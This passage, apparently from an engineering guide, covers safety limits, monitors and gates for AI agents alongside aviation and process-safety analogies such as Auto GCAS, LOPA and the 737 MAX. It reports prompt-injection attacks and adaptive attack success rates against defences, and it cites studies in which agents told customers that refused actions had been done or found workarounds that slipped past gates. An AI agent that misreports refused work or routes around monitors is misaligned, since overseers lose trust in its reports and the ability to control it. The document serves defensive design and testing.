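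1. It reads the aircraft's position and motion from the navigation system.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now, with a roll to wings level and a pull-up at 5 g.
3. It compares that path with a digital map of the terrain, plus a buffer.
4. If the path touches the buffered terrain, the system takes over and flies the recovery.

The pilot hears warnings as the danger grows. Once the aircraft is sure to clear the ground, control returns to the pilot.

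Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, for instance to attack targets on the ground, so a system that takes over early to be safe can interrupt them. To find out how late the system could act, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive at the ground at various speeds and angles and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. They measured the time available, which is how much longer the pilot could have waited before the recovery would just scrape the ground. Hobbs and colleagues report that this led to a criterion of 1.5 seconds. When less time than that is available, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so a takeover isn't a nuisance. At 400 knots, 1.5 seconds is about 300 metres of flight.

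A last-moment takeover is unpleasant for someone who is awake and in control. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) compared two safety filters in a racing simulator with 83 people. One took full control at the edge of the safe set, and the other changed the driver's steering and braking gradually. Drivers felt more in control and more comfortable with the gradual filter, which was at least as good at keeping them safe. Gradual correction suits racing drivers, who stay near the limit for the whole lap, but a pilot on a low attack run would probably object to a system that kept nudging the aircraft upwards.

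### What the order of requirements meant in practice

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked doing no harm first and not interfering second, both ahead of preventing collisions. Shapiro explains in *Point of Recovery*, an article for the US Air Force's *Airman* magazine, that under the first requirement the system must not make the aircraft lose controlled flight or exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot. The system therefore doesn't take over during aerial refuelling, when a sudden pull-up could make the aircraft hit the tanker, or when the aircraft is too slow to complete the manoeuvre. The second requirement rules out takeovers during landing, when the aircraft is supposed to approach the ground.

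Both requirements mean that the system will not prevent some crashes. The designers accepted this partly because a trained pilot is normally in control. The pilot can also choose between a normal setting and one with smaller buffers for low flying, or switch the system off. According to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*, the pilot can end a recovery at any time. A pilot who can no longer tell which way is up can also start one by hand.

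An AI controller should have only the last of these powers, because a limit that the AI can switch off does not constrain it. A person supervising the AI may still need to override a limit, for example if the map wrongly shows a hill.

Before Auto GCAS entered service, it made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, in a test programme that ended in 2010. Its best-known rescue came in May 2016, when a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona at more than 400 knots. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic voice called "altitude" and then "pull up", and the instructor, watching from another aircraft, shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS then rolled the aircraft upright and pulled up, levelling off less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor learned only afterwards, from the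 cockpit recording, that the student hadn't flown the recovery.

Sources differ on how many aircraft and pilots the system has saved. The latest dated official total that covers both appears to come from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system. It gives 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the most recent rescue in July 2020. The Air Force Safety Center's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* page dates this announcement to 1 July 2021. Other totals are higher:

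| Source | Date | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, as reported by The Aviationist | April 2022 | 12 F-16s and 3 F-22s |
| AFRL web page | Undated | 11 aircraft and 12 pilots |
| Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer | Undated | 12 F-16s and 13 pilots |

The figures come from The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022), AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The figures with dates are more than four years old, so the number today is probably higher.

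The totals also depend on what counts as a rescue. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* reports that the Air Force Safety Center credits the system with saving three F-22s, while Lockheed Martin accepts only one. In one disputed case, an alarm sounded 1,540 feet above the sea and the pilot pulled up without the system taking control. The Safety Center counts it because the pilot was disoriented and, without the alarm, would probably have hit the water or at least gone below the permitted altitude. By that standard, a warning can be enough to save an aircraft if the pilot is conscious.

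### Returning control

Designers have to decide when a fallback should give control back. An unlatched system returns control as soon as the danger has passed, while a latched one keeps the fallback running until a separate release condition is met, such as a person pressing a reset button. Auto GCAS uses a temporary latch, which continues the recovery until the aircraft is on a path clear of the terrain.

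An unlatched system can switch back and forth many times a second, which engineers call chatter. Suppose a warehouse robot has a speed limit of 5 m/s, and its monitor checks the speed ten times a second. The AI accelerates at 1 m/s², and the fallback brakes at the same rate. At 5.0 m/s the fallback takes over, and a tenth of a second later the speed is 4.9 m/s. The AI then gets control back and accelerates to 5.0 m/s again, so the controller changes at every check.

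The remedy is hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for taking control and giving it back. If the fallback takes over at 5.0 m/s and gives control back at 4.0 m/s, the fallback brakes for a full second, and the AI then accelerates for a full second.

| When control returns to the AI | Changes of controller | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as the speed is below 5.0 m/s | 10 a second | 4.95 m/s |
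| When the speed falls to 4.0 m/s | 1 a second | 4.5 m/s |
| When a person resets the robot | 1 in total | 0 once it has stopped |

A wider gap between the thresholds means fewer switches but a lower speed. A barrier function avoids switching altogether.

The refund agent's cap of $4,500 an hour should latch, so that once it is reached, refunds stay blocked until somebody resets the monitor. Suppose a fault pays out $4,500 in ten minutes. Without a latch, those payments drop out of the 60-minute total an hour later, and the agent can pay out another $4,500 before staff stop it at the two-hour mark. With a latch, the loss stops at $4,500, plus up to $1,000 for a payment already in progress. A slower fault that stays just under the cap never triggers the latch, so the cap must still be low enough that the company can absorb two hours of such losses. One unusually busy hour could also trigger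 the latch and block all refunds until the reset.

### When the monitor itself fails

A monitor can crash, lose its data or take too long to answer. If the system then carries on without the limit, it fails open. If it blocks everything the monitor should have checked, it fails closed. In a power cut, a fire exit should fail open so that people can leave, while a bank vault should fail closed and stay locked.

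Auto GCAS fails open. If a component it relies on has failed, it doesn't take over, because false readings could make it crash the plane. The pilot loses the protection but can still fly. The refund agent should fail closed, since a late refund does less damage than an unlimited number of wrong ones.

If the monitor on an aircraft flown by an AI fails, failing open leaves an unverified controller with no limit, and blocking the controller's commands leaves nothing flying the aircraft. The aircraft therefore needs an independent fallback that takes over when the monitor's regular heartbeat signal stops, and then flies a holding circle or lands. The fallback mustn't depend on the part that failed. For example, a holding circle that needs accurate positions won't help if the navigation unit is broken.

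If the system fails closed, no customer gets a refund while the refund monitor is down, and anyone who can crash it can shut down the service. Managers may then be tempted to bypass the monitor. The company can reduce that temptation by deciding separately for each tool whether it fails open or closed. Looking up the shop's opening hours can continue without a monitor, but payments and access to customer records must stop. The company also needs to set a time limit, perhaps two seconds, after which a missing answer from the monitor counts as a denial. Otherwise, a slow monitor leaves the agent waiting, and a programmer may later remove the delay by letting the call through without approval.

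### Telling an agent compared with blocking it

A simpler alternative to blocking a software agent's action is to tell the agent that the action is wrong. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) measures how much difference blocking makes.

Their agents managed simulated purchasing projects over 44 turns of conversation. The user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one and sometimes mentioned a finished step again. The agent had to carry out each permitted step once and repeat a finished step only if the user clearly ordered it. A project counted as a success only if the agent made no mistakes. A program checked this by matching the exact codes of the steps the agent had carried out.

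All the agents had the same rules, but they worked under four conditions. The first group had only the conversation. The second also got an accurate checklist, while the third instead got an instruction each turn, such as "already done". The fourth got the instruction and an enforcement gate, which refused any step that was blocked, cancelled or already complete. The table shows the success rates for ten-step projects. Each rate is based on 128 projects.

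| Help | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B, reasoning before each reply | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| Accurate checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| Instruction each turn | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| Instruction and gate | 98% | 95% | 98% |

The agents often repeated finished work even when the checklist marked it as done. One agent acknowledged that a step was complete and then did it again. Qwen3-235B succeeded in 70% of projects with a status list that it wrote itself and nobody verified, compared with 55% with the accurate checklist.

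The gate's advantage shrinks as models improve. When Qwen3-235B reasoned before replying, the difference between the instruction and the gate was too small to be statistically clear. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model, completed all 32 of its projects from the conversation alone when it reasoned and the rules stated that each step happens once. The scoring also somewhat favours the gate, because it counted a mistake when an agent quoted a step's code while refusing to repeat the step. Under more lenient scoring, the gate's lead over instructions for Qwen3-235B was no longer clear. But the simulated user was always cooperative, so the results don't show that a capable model could do without a gate when someone tries to mislead it.

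A gate can also block the right action. In one test, a language model matched each request to a step, and it was almost perfect when requests used standard wording. After another model reworded the requests, matching accuracy fell to about 97.7%, or roughly one wrong match per project, and success with the gate fell from 100% to 78%. In a different test, PM-Bench, the agent had to judge from ordinary text whether a planned action was due. A gate that enforced the matching model's judgement reduced the smaller agent's score from 63% to 55%. It refused about 22 choices per run, 17 of which were correct.

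On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, where a written policy settles most cases, the gate raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%. It made no difference to the smaller model, which rarely attempted actions that violated the policy. Blocking therefore helps when violations are common and the monitor can detect them from reliable records. When the decision depends on interpreting text, showing the agent the record may work better, unless a mistake would be too serious to risk.

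### Feedback and retries after a denial

An agent that doesn't notice an action was refused can mislead the customer. In the purchasing projects, the gate at first reported refusals only on the next turn. With the smaller model, the agent's reply implied that the work was done for 70 of 86 refused actions. When Zhang and colleagues had the gate report refusals in the same turn, this happened in none of 89 cases, and the success rate didn't change.

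A useful denial gives the reason and a permitted next step. Suppose a customer returns a $240 coat and the agent can refund at most $200 without approval. If the system replies only "denied", the agent may try two payments of $120. A better reply is "Refunds over $200 need a person's approval. Don't split the payment. Transfer the customer to staff." For fraud checks, the message should reveal less, because a dishonest customer who learned the exact threshold could stay just below it.

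Agents also find workarounds that break no recorded rule. In another version of the purchasing test, when the user asked for a blocked step, the smaller agent sometimes carried out the missing earlier steps and then the requested one. The gate allowed every call because each was valid when it was made. A stricter gate that also refused any step the user hadn't requested raised success from 88% to 96%.

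How many retries to allow depends on why the call failed:

- If the payment system times out, the agent can try again after a pause, using the same request number so that the system doesn't pay twice.
- If a coded rule denies the call, an identical call will fail until the state changes. The agent should get a chance or two to correct the arguments and then pass the case on.
- If a model judge denies the call, repetition is dangerous, because the judge may answer differently next time.

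Suppose a judge wrongly approves 5% of harmful requests, and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of ten attempts is approved is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A limit of three attempts reduces it to about 14%. Real attempts aren't fully independent, but an attacker who rewords the request each time may succeed more often than these figures suggest. The monitor should therefore record a judge's denial and apply it to later versions of the same request.

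The limit has to count attempts for each combination of customer and purpose. If it counted only identical calls, the agent could restart the count by changing the amount by a cent. If it reset with each conversation, the customer could open a new one. After the third denial, the monitor can latch the refund tool for that customer and send the case to staff, while the agent continues to answer questions. If many unrelated customers reach the same limit, staff should check the rule before they look for an attacker.

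## Testing the limits and estimating the remaining risk

A test has to measure both missed attacks and interruptions to useful work on the same limit, because a monitor can avoid the first by blocking every tool call or the second by allowing every call. Even a good score covers only the actions that the testers tried, so a company also has to estimate how much harm could still get through.

### What to measure

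Five measures cover most of what a company needs to know. The examples are invented results for the refund agent.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | Harmful actions that went through, as a share of all harmful actions attempted | 6 of 200, or 3% |
| False blocks | Harmless actions stopped, as a share of all harmless actions attempted | 8 of 1,000, or 0.8% |
| Tasks completed | Success rate with the limit, compared with the rate without it | 90%, down from 93% |
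| Delay | Time added to a typical call and to the slowest calls | 10 and 40 milliseconds |
| Coverage | Actions the monitor checked, as a share of all actions that took effect | 990 of 1,000 refunds, or 99% |

The monitor's log contains only the actions that the monitor checked, so the company has to compare it with a separate record, such as the payment system's, to find the actions it missed. In the example, ten refunds reached the payment system by a route that bypassed the monitor. An attacker who finds that route can send every refund through it, so a gap of 1% in ordinary use could let through all of that attacker's refunds.

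Tests of a limit need a comparison without it because agents also fail on their own. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, gave GPT-5.6 Terra 52 harmless office tasks. With no defence, the agent left out a necessary tool call in four of them. When a second model judged every call, the number rose to six, so the judge was responsible for at most two of the six failures.

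Percentages can also hide a change in how much the agent does. In the airline tests of *NOMOS*, which turns written policies into coded rules, the share of data-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. The total number of data-changing calls also fell, from 353 to 116. Both figures could fall if an agent gave up on its tasks, but this one completed them more reliably than before.

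### Four ways to test a limit

| Test | What the testers do | What a good result establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks | Replay a standard list | The limit stops those attacks | Attacks designed to get past this limit |
| Adaptive attack | Revise the attacks after each attempt | The limit withstood this attacker for this many attempts | A more skilful or patient attacker |
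| Assumed hijack | Treat the agent as fully under the attacker's control | A bound on harm that doesn't depend on the model | Sequences of calls that the testers didn't find |
| Formal proof | Have a solver check the rules against every possible request | The rules have a stated property | Whether the rules are right and their facts are true |

Replaying fixed attacks takes little effort and gives comparable results, so it suits a routine check after every change to the rules, but it is weak evidence of security. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed attack with attacks that a language model rewrote over six rounds, using only each version's success rate as feedback. One of the defences tested was PIGuard, a classifier that removes text resembling a hidden instruction. It stopped every fixed attack on an agent running on GPT-4o-mini but let 28.0% of the rewritten ones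 succeed.

Other tests show a similar gap. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measured the success rate of the most successful attack on each of several defences for a small model. These rates averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. *MetaPI* (2026) generated 183 attacks from existing agent tasks and found no defence that did well at both stopping attacks and preserving useful work.

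Rules on actions resisted attacks better in these experiments than filters on text, because rewording an instruction doesn't change which tool call it leads to. Ma and colleagues' adaptive attacks on the same GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence and 7.7% of the time with Progent. They argue that defences that track where data came from, such as CaMeL, are immune to rewording as long as their policies are correct.

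In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) attacked the language model that updates Progent's rules during a task, which seemed the easiest part of Progent to fool. Fixed attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it, while the tailored attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. The researchers caution that their attack may have been weak, since disguising the instruction probably made the agent less likely to follow it. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27%. The agent ran on a small model, and the researchers did not test attacks that use only permitted actions.

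The number of attempts matters as much as the method. Narisetty and colleagues quote results for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent. An adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had been an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred would have succeeded 99% of the time, so some targets evidently resisted repeated attempts. A test that stopped after one attempt would have measured less than a tenth of the risk from an attacker who made a hundred.

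An average over all tasks can mislead too. PIGuard let 17.3% of adaptive attacks succeed when the user's request specified every detail, but 54.2% when the user told the agent to follow whatever instructions a document contained.

### Testing without the model

Testers can run the assumed-hijack test that Tiffany and colleagues used on *Sapien* for the refund agent without a language model. A short program can take the agent's place and request every refund it can generate.

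In a conversation with Maya, that program can refund only her orders, up to the price paid, and at most $500 a day. An attacker with many customer accounts could take more, until refunds reached $4,500 in an hour and the cap latched. These limits give the company a maximum loss that still holds when it changes the model.

Testers can find other mistakes before anything runs. *NOMOS* uses a language model to draft rules and ordinary code to check them. One written policy required the agent to authenticate the user before doing anything else. The drafted rule blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have started. The checks repaired or rejected 37% of the drafted airline rules and 13% of the retail ones for faults that would have stopped them working properly.

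A second check applied the rules to recordings of an agent that had worked without them. In successful runs from a trial domain, one rule would have refused 95.9% of the calls it applied to. Such replays find false blocks with little effort, but they can't show how many tasks the agent would still complete under the rules, because a recorded agent can't react to a refusal.

Some policy engines now run such checks automatically. When a developer attaches rules to a gateway, AWS analyses them together and rejects the set if, for example, two rules conflict.

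A rule can pass all these checks and still be wrong. In one *NOMOS* test with travel tasks, an attacker's calendar entry got through because the coded rule was weaker than the written policy. The rule was valid, so only comparing it with the policy or testing it with an attack could have revealed the mistake.

### Faults in the test itself

Shaw audited an existing test of 43 prompt injections and found that 39 had never reached the agent. The test program inserted an attack only if a description field exactly matched one of four phrases. Otherwise it ran the task without the attack, reported no error and counted the run as an attack.

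The same program counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used a tool that the attacker wanted, whatever the arguments. In a test of the refund agent, this would count a legitimate refund as theft, because both use issue_refund. When Shaw rescored 258 recorded runs by both the tool and its arguments, the success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%. For one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was 62.8% in the original test and zero in the corrected test, although the model read the hidden instruction in 41 of the 43 cases.

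These faults made the agents look worse than they were, but a limit can also look perfect because the attack was missing or the agent was unable to act. Another small model in the study couldn't produce a valid tool call, so Shaw treated its security as unmeasurable instead of recording a score of zero.

Testers can guard against this by also running every attack with the limit off. In the Progent experiment, attacks on a set of office tasks never succeeded, with or without Progent, so those tasks could not be used to judge its effect. The test program should also not start unless the attack is somewhere the agent will read it and the attacker's goal is achievable. Shaw's corrected version makes both checks and saves a full trace of every run so others can recalculate the results.

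### A tool-call firewall

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents a firewall that checks an agent's tool calls before they run. The firewall extracts all the text from a call's arguments, compares it with 22 patterns typical of attacks, and applies any rules the company has written. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. In the paper's main example, the user wants a summary of customer feedback, but a hidden instruction makes the agent send the database a second command that deletes a table of logs.

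The firewall blocked all 48 attacks in the test, stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call. These are good results for a first test, but each shows less than it may seem to.

The firewall blocked all 48 attacks, but its true miss rate, m, could still be above zero. Suppose for now that the attacks were a random sample of those it will face. The chance of blocking all 48 is then (1 − m)⁴⁸. If m were 6%, this would be 0.94⁴⁸, or about 5%. The result therefore rules out miss rates above about 6% with 95% confidence, but it doesn't rule out lower ones. For larger tests, blocking all n attacks rules out miss rates above about 3/n with the same confidence.

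| Attacks tested, with no misses | Highest miss rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 48 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Only two of the 48 attacks were attempts to send data out, so the test hardly narrows down the miss rate for that category (first row). Shaw reports a similar bound of up to 8.2% after 0 successes in 43 attacks, using a slightly more cautious formula. Small tests are also poor at comparing defences. Shaw calculates that a test needs 62 attacks on each defence to reliably detect a fall in attack success from 60% to 35%.

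Yuan and colleagues assembled the 48 attacks from published techniques rather than sampling them at random, and the firewall uses patterns to detect many of the same techniques. They acknowledge that new variants may get through. Some harmful calls contain no suspicious text. For instance, a $45 refund on another customer's order looks like any other refund, so only a rule written by the company would stop it.

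### When harmful calls are rare

As with VIGIL's alarms, a 1.2% rate of false blocks can produce many false blocks for each attack when attacks are rare. If one call in 10,000 is harmful, the other 9,999 produce about 120 false blocks, so people checking the blocked calls will find about 120 harmless ones for each harmful one, even if the firewall never misses an attack. Checking them would take over an hour at 33 seconds each, the median in one of the approval-prompt experiments by Hossain and colleagues. If one call in 100 were harmful, there would be about 1.2 false blocks for each harmful call.

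False blocks also add up within a task. An agent that makes 50 calls per task, each with an independent 1.2% chance of a false block, would have at least one false block in 45% of its tasks.

Given the size of the test, the true rate of false blocks could be from about 0.6% to 2.6%, and it depends heavily on the agent's work. All six false blocks were database queries containing the word OR, which also appears in a common attack. An agent that often writes such queries would be wrongly blocked far more than 1.2% of the time, while one that never queries a database might not be wrongly blocked at all. The company can relax the check for OR for a particular tool, but it then has to repeat the attacks on that tool.

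The firewall's delay is the least worrying result. Only one call in 100 waited more than 23.1 milliseconds for the firewall, while the language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. The researchers measured this on a local installation, so a firewall in a distant data centre would take longer. A call that the firewall holds for a person can wait up to five minutes.

The test didn't measure what share of tool calls the firewall checks. The firewall modifies the software through which the agent receives the model's responses, so it can't check a call that reaches a tool some other way.

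### Safety integrity levels and layers of protection

Process engineers estimate a similar risk, the probability that a protective system will fail when needed, which they call the probability of failure on demand. Suppose the automatic shutdown, or trip, on a pressure vessel has a 2% chance each year of developing a hidden fault, and engineers test it once a year. On average, a fault will have been there for half a year when they find it. The probability that the trip is broken when the pressure rises is therefore about 0.02 × ½ = 0.01. Testing every six months halves this to about 0.005.

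The international standard for functional safety, IEC 61508, groups these probabilities into safety integrity levels (SILs).

| Level | How often the system may fail when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 |

A level also includes requirements for how engineers design, build and maintain the system, because a calculation of random faults doesn't cover design mistakes.

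Engineers often choose the level using layers of protection analysis (LOPA). They take one accident scenario, estimate how often it would start, and multiply by each layer's probability of failure. Suppose a valve sticks and pressure starts to rise once in ten years. Operators fail to respond to the alarm one time in 10, and the relief valve fails one time in 100. Without a trip, the vessel would burst 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. If the company's target is once in a million years, the trip may fail at most one time in 100, which calls for SIL 2. The trip that engineers test every six months meets the numerical requirement.

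Aviation sets a stricter target. According to Hobbs and colleagues, rules for commercial aircraft use the term "extremely improbable" for a failure that occurs about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can confirm such a rate by flying, because the 3/n approximation would require three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight for a single aircraft. Engineers instead combine test data on individual parts with an analysis of how the parts could fail together, and they follow strict procedures for writing software.

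These methods suit a monitor's hardware and software, which can crash or lose their connection much as a trip can break. They fit a model judge poorly because an attacker deliberately looks for requests that the judge gets wrong, whereas the pressure in a vessel is usually no more likely to rise when the trip is broken.

### Failures with a shared cause

Multiplying the layers' failure rates is valid only if the layers fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) illustrates how much depends on this assumption with ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. If they failed independently, all ten would fail together only once in ten billion times. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same multiplication rule for layers of security and notes that it needs correcting when the layers do not fail independently.

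Suppose thieves try 20 times a year to get the refund company to send a large refund to a new card. A model judge misses 10% of these attempts, the person who approves refunds misses 20%, and staff who check payments during a one-hour hold miss 50%. If the layers are independent, the thieves succeed 20 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2 times a year, or once every five years.

Suppose that in one attempt out of 20, the thief has already broken into the customer's account and changed the phone number. All three layers rely on the account record, so the thief passes all three. That attempt causes one loss a year. The other 19 cause 19 × 0.01 = 0.19, so the total is about 1.2 losses a year, six times the first estimate.

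*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) describes this effect for two barriers. If q_cc is the probability that a shared cause defeats both, and q₁ and q₂ are their failure probabilities when it doesn't, then

probability that both fail = q_cc + (1 − q_cc) q₁q₂

When q₁ and q₂ are small, q_cc makes up most of the total, so improving a single layer reduces the total very little. If the refund company reduced its judge's misses from 10% to 1%, losses would fall only from about 1.2 to 1.0 a year. Removing the shared cause would reduce them to 0.2.

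Shared causes of failure are a familiar problem in industry. *Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023), a bulletin from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes a petrol overflow in equipment that recovers fuel vapour. The overfill protection depended on the ordinary control system, so it failed when that system did.

Engineers can miss such connections even when they are looking for them. After petrol overflowed from a tank and exploded at England's Buncefield depot in 2005, investigators called for high-integrity overfill protection. HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* records their recommendation that the industry systematically assess the required safety integrity levels (SILs). A paper from the pipeline operators' association, UKOPA (2008), reports that regulators then examined a sample of these assessments and found fundamental errors.

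The usual remedy is to make the layers different. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* suggests that they measure different quantities, use different technologies or have separate power supplies. At the refund company, the approver could call the phone number that was on file last month, and the staff who check held payments could ask the card issuer who owns the new card. Using two language models from different companies helps less, because they were trained on much of the same text and the same story may deceive both.

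To test for shared causes, the company should send each attempt through every layer, even after one layer has stopped it. Out of 1,000 attempts, independent layers would let about 10 through, but the layers in this example would let through about 60. The test works only if it includes altered accounts, because testers who don't think to include them would find about 10 and wrongly conclude that the layers are independent.

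### The three-layer proposal

In the position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (May 2026), Bensalem, Dong and colleagues propose a way to calculate an overall probability of safety for AI agents. Their example is a robot in a care home that has to visit residents in Rooms 12, 15 and 18 and bring them water if they need it.

- The user layer checks the plan against the request and the home's policies before the robot moves. It would reject a plan to enter a room during rest hours.
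- The operational layer checks whether present conditions are within the operational design domain. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way.
- The functional layer controls the robot's movements, for example with barrier functions. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that an agent needs all three layers because the information for each check becomes available at a different time. For example, nobody can know before the robot sets out whether a resident will step in front of it. This is a good reason to check at several stages, but their claim that three layers are necessary is partly a matter of definition, because they count a single program that makes the three checks in turn as three layers with hidden boundaries.

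Each layer has a contract stating that, if its assumptions hold, its guarantee holds with a certain probability. The guarantee of one layer supplies the assumption of the next, which gives

P(safe) = P(user layer holds) × P(operational layer holds, given the first) × P(functional layer holds, given both)

The formula doesn't require the layers to be independent, because each probability takes the earlier layers into account. With illustrative values of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96, the result is about 0.86. If the company knows only each layer's overall success rate, say 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, the lowest possible result is 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77.

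The formula resembles the one used in LOPA, but the layers combine differently. In LOPA, the vessel survives if any one layer works, whereas the care robot is safe only if all three do, since a perfect collision detector won't stop it from entering the wrong room. Shared causes make failures coincide, which raises the risk in LOPA but lowers it for the robot. The robot's layers fail in 5%, 10% and 8% of runs, so 23% of runs are unsafe if the failures never coincide, but only 10% are if they coincide as much as possible. A company that confused the two kinds of layer could mistake a dangerous shared cause for one that reduces risk.

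The most serious objection to the proposal is that nobody yet knows how to measure the probabilities. Standard statistical methods assume that test runs are independent samples from a stable source, but each step of an agent's run depends on the previous ones, and the company has to measure everything again after changing the model. If several layers use the same language model, their failures are linked in ways that are hard to estimate. Bensalem and colleagues raise these problems themselves and describe statistical methods that each solve part of them. They regard their formulas as a target for certification and don't claim that anyone could use them to certify a robot today.

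Their example shows how uncertain the inputs are. They based the 0.95 partly on published results for AgentSpec, whose rules flagged 79% of the risky Python programs in one test. Replacing 0.95 with 0.79 lowers the overall probability from 0.86 to 0.71. Even 0.86 would be far too low for a care home, because a robot making 20 rounds a day would average almost three unsafe ones.

The objection is much stronger for attacks than for ordinary mistakes. If the model, tools and customers stay roughly the same, a company can estimate how often its agent makes mistakes by checking a large random sample of the agent's work. An attacker doesn't draw requests at random. Bensalem and colleagues mostly leave security aside.

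### Figures that a company can defend

A company can work out some useful figures without knowing how likely the model is to fail. The refund agent's limits cap the loss from one fault at $10,000, provided that every payment goes through the monitor, the monitor's records are correct and staff respond within two hours. If the company expects up to three faults a year, it can plan for losses of up to $30,000. The number of faults is a guess, but each one beyond the third adds at most $10,000.

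No similar cap exists for an email that reveals a customer's medical condition. For such harms, the company has to either rely on an estimated miss rate that allows for shared causes or keep the information where the agent can't read it.

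## Keeping limits valid in service

A limit can be right when it is introduced and wrong a year later, even if nobody has changed it. The $10,000 bound on the refund company's losses depends on correct records, on staff who respond within two hours, and on every payment passing through the monitor. If one of these changes, the monitor keeps applying the same rule and its output looks the same. A limit can become invalid because the monitor's data is wrong, the system meets conditions its designers left out, the system gains authority nobody meant to give it, or people gradually loosen the rules.

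### Wrong facts: the Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. Another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed in March 2019 and killed 157. On both flights, an automatic function called MCAS (Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle.

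Boeing added MCAS so that the aircraft would handle as regulators require when the wing is close to stalling. It was not strictly a safety filter, but it had the parts of an operating limit: a sensor reading, a threshold, and a command that took effect without the pilot's consent.

The sensor on the Lion Air jet was a refurbished part. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that a Florida repair shop had miscalibrated it and that the airline's mechanic did not detect the fault after installing it. The official Indonesian investigation, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), lists nine contributing factors. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) quotes one of them, that MCAS relied on a single sensor. This reliance was a design mistake from the start, but the aircraft type had carried passengers for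 17 months before a bad repair exposed it.

Boeing had counted on the pilots as the fallback. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* explains that the company followed official guidance that pilots would respond to a change within three seconds. The Lion Air crew took longer. Boeing had also rated the hazard of a false activation as "Major", two grades below catastrophic, and the investigators found that this rating didn't fit repeated MCAS activations. Each push was limited in size, but MCAS could push again seconds after the pilots had corrected it, and nothing limited the total. The refund agent also had no limit on the total when it could pay ten refunds of $200.

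The crews also had trouble working out what was wrong. The US accident investigator, the NTSB, found that they faced several alarms at once, which the certification assumptions had not allowed for. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, Boeing had rejected a light to show that MCAS was acting.

The same Lion Air aircraft had nearly crashed the day before, when another crew met the same fault, switched off the automatic trim and landed safely. But that crew didn't write in the log that a stall warning had run continuously or that they had used the emergency procedure. The official findings, as the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces them, list this omission because it left the mechanics in Jakarta and the next crew without the information.

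A protective function is therefore itself a hazard, and designers should analyze it the same way as the controller it limits. In STPA, the second kind of unsafe control action is a command given when it causes a hazard. For MCAS, this would be "MCAS lowers the nose when the nose is not too high". Before US regulators let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and stay off if they disagree, to act only once per event, and never to push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up. Comparing two sensors can reveal a disagreement but not which sensor is wrong. Switching off is the right response only because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS.

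A refund monitor can also start miscounting without raising an error. Suppose the payment provider reports amounts in cents, which the monitor divides by 100, and then the provider switches to dollars. The monitor now counts each $200 refund as $2, so its $4,500 hourly cap would allow 2,250 refunds, worth $450,000. The payment account limits the loss independently of the monitor's arithmetic, because its $10,000 balance would run out after 50 refunds. A check that the amount the provider confirms equals the amount the monitor approved would catch the error at the first payment.

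### Conditions outside the model: Waymo on the freeway

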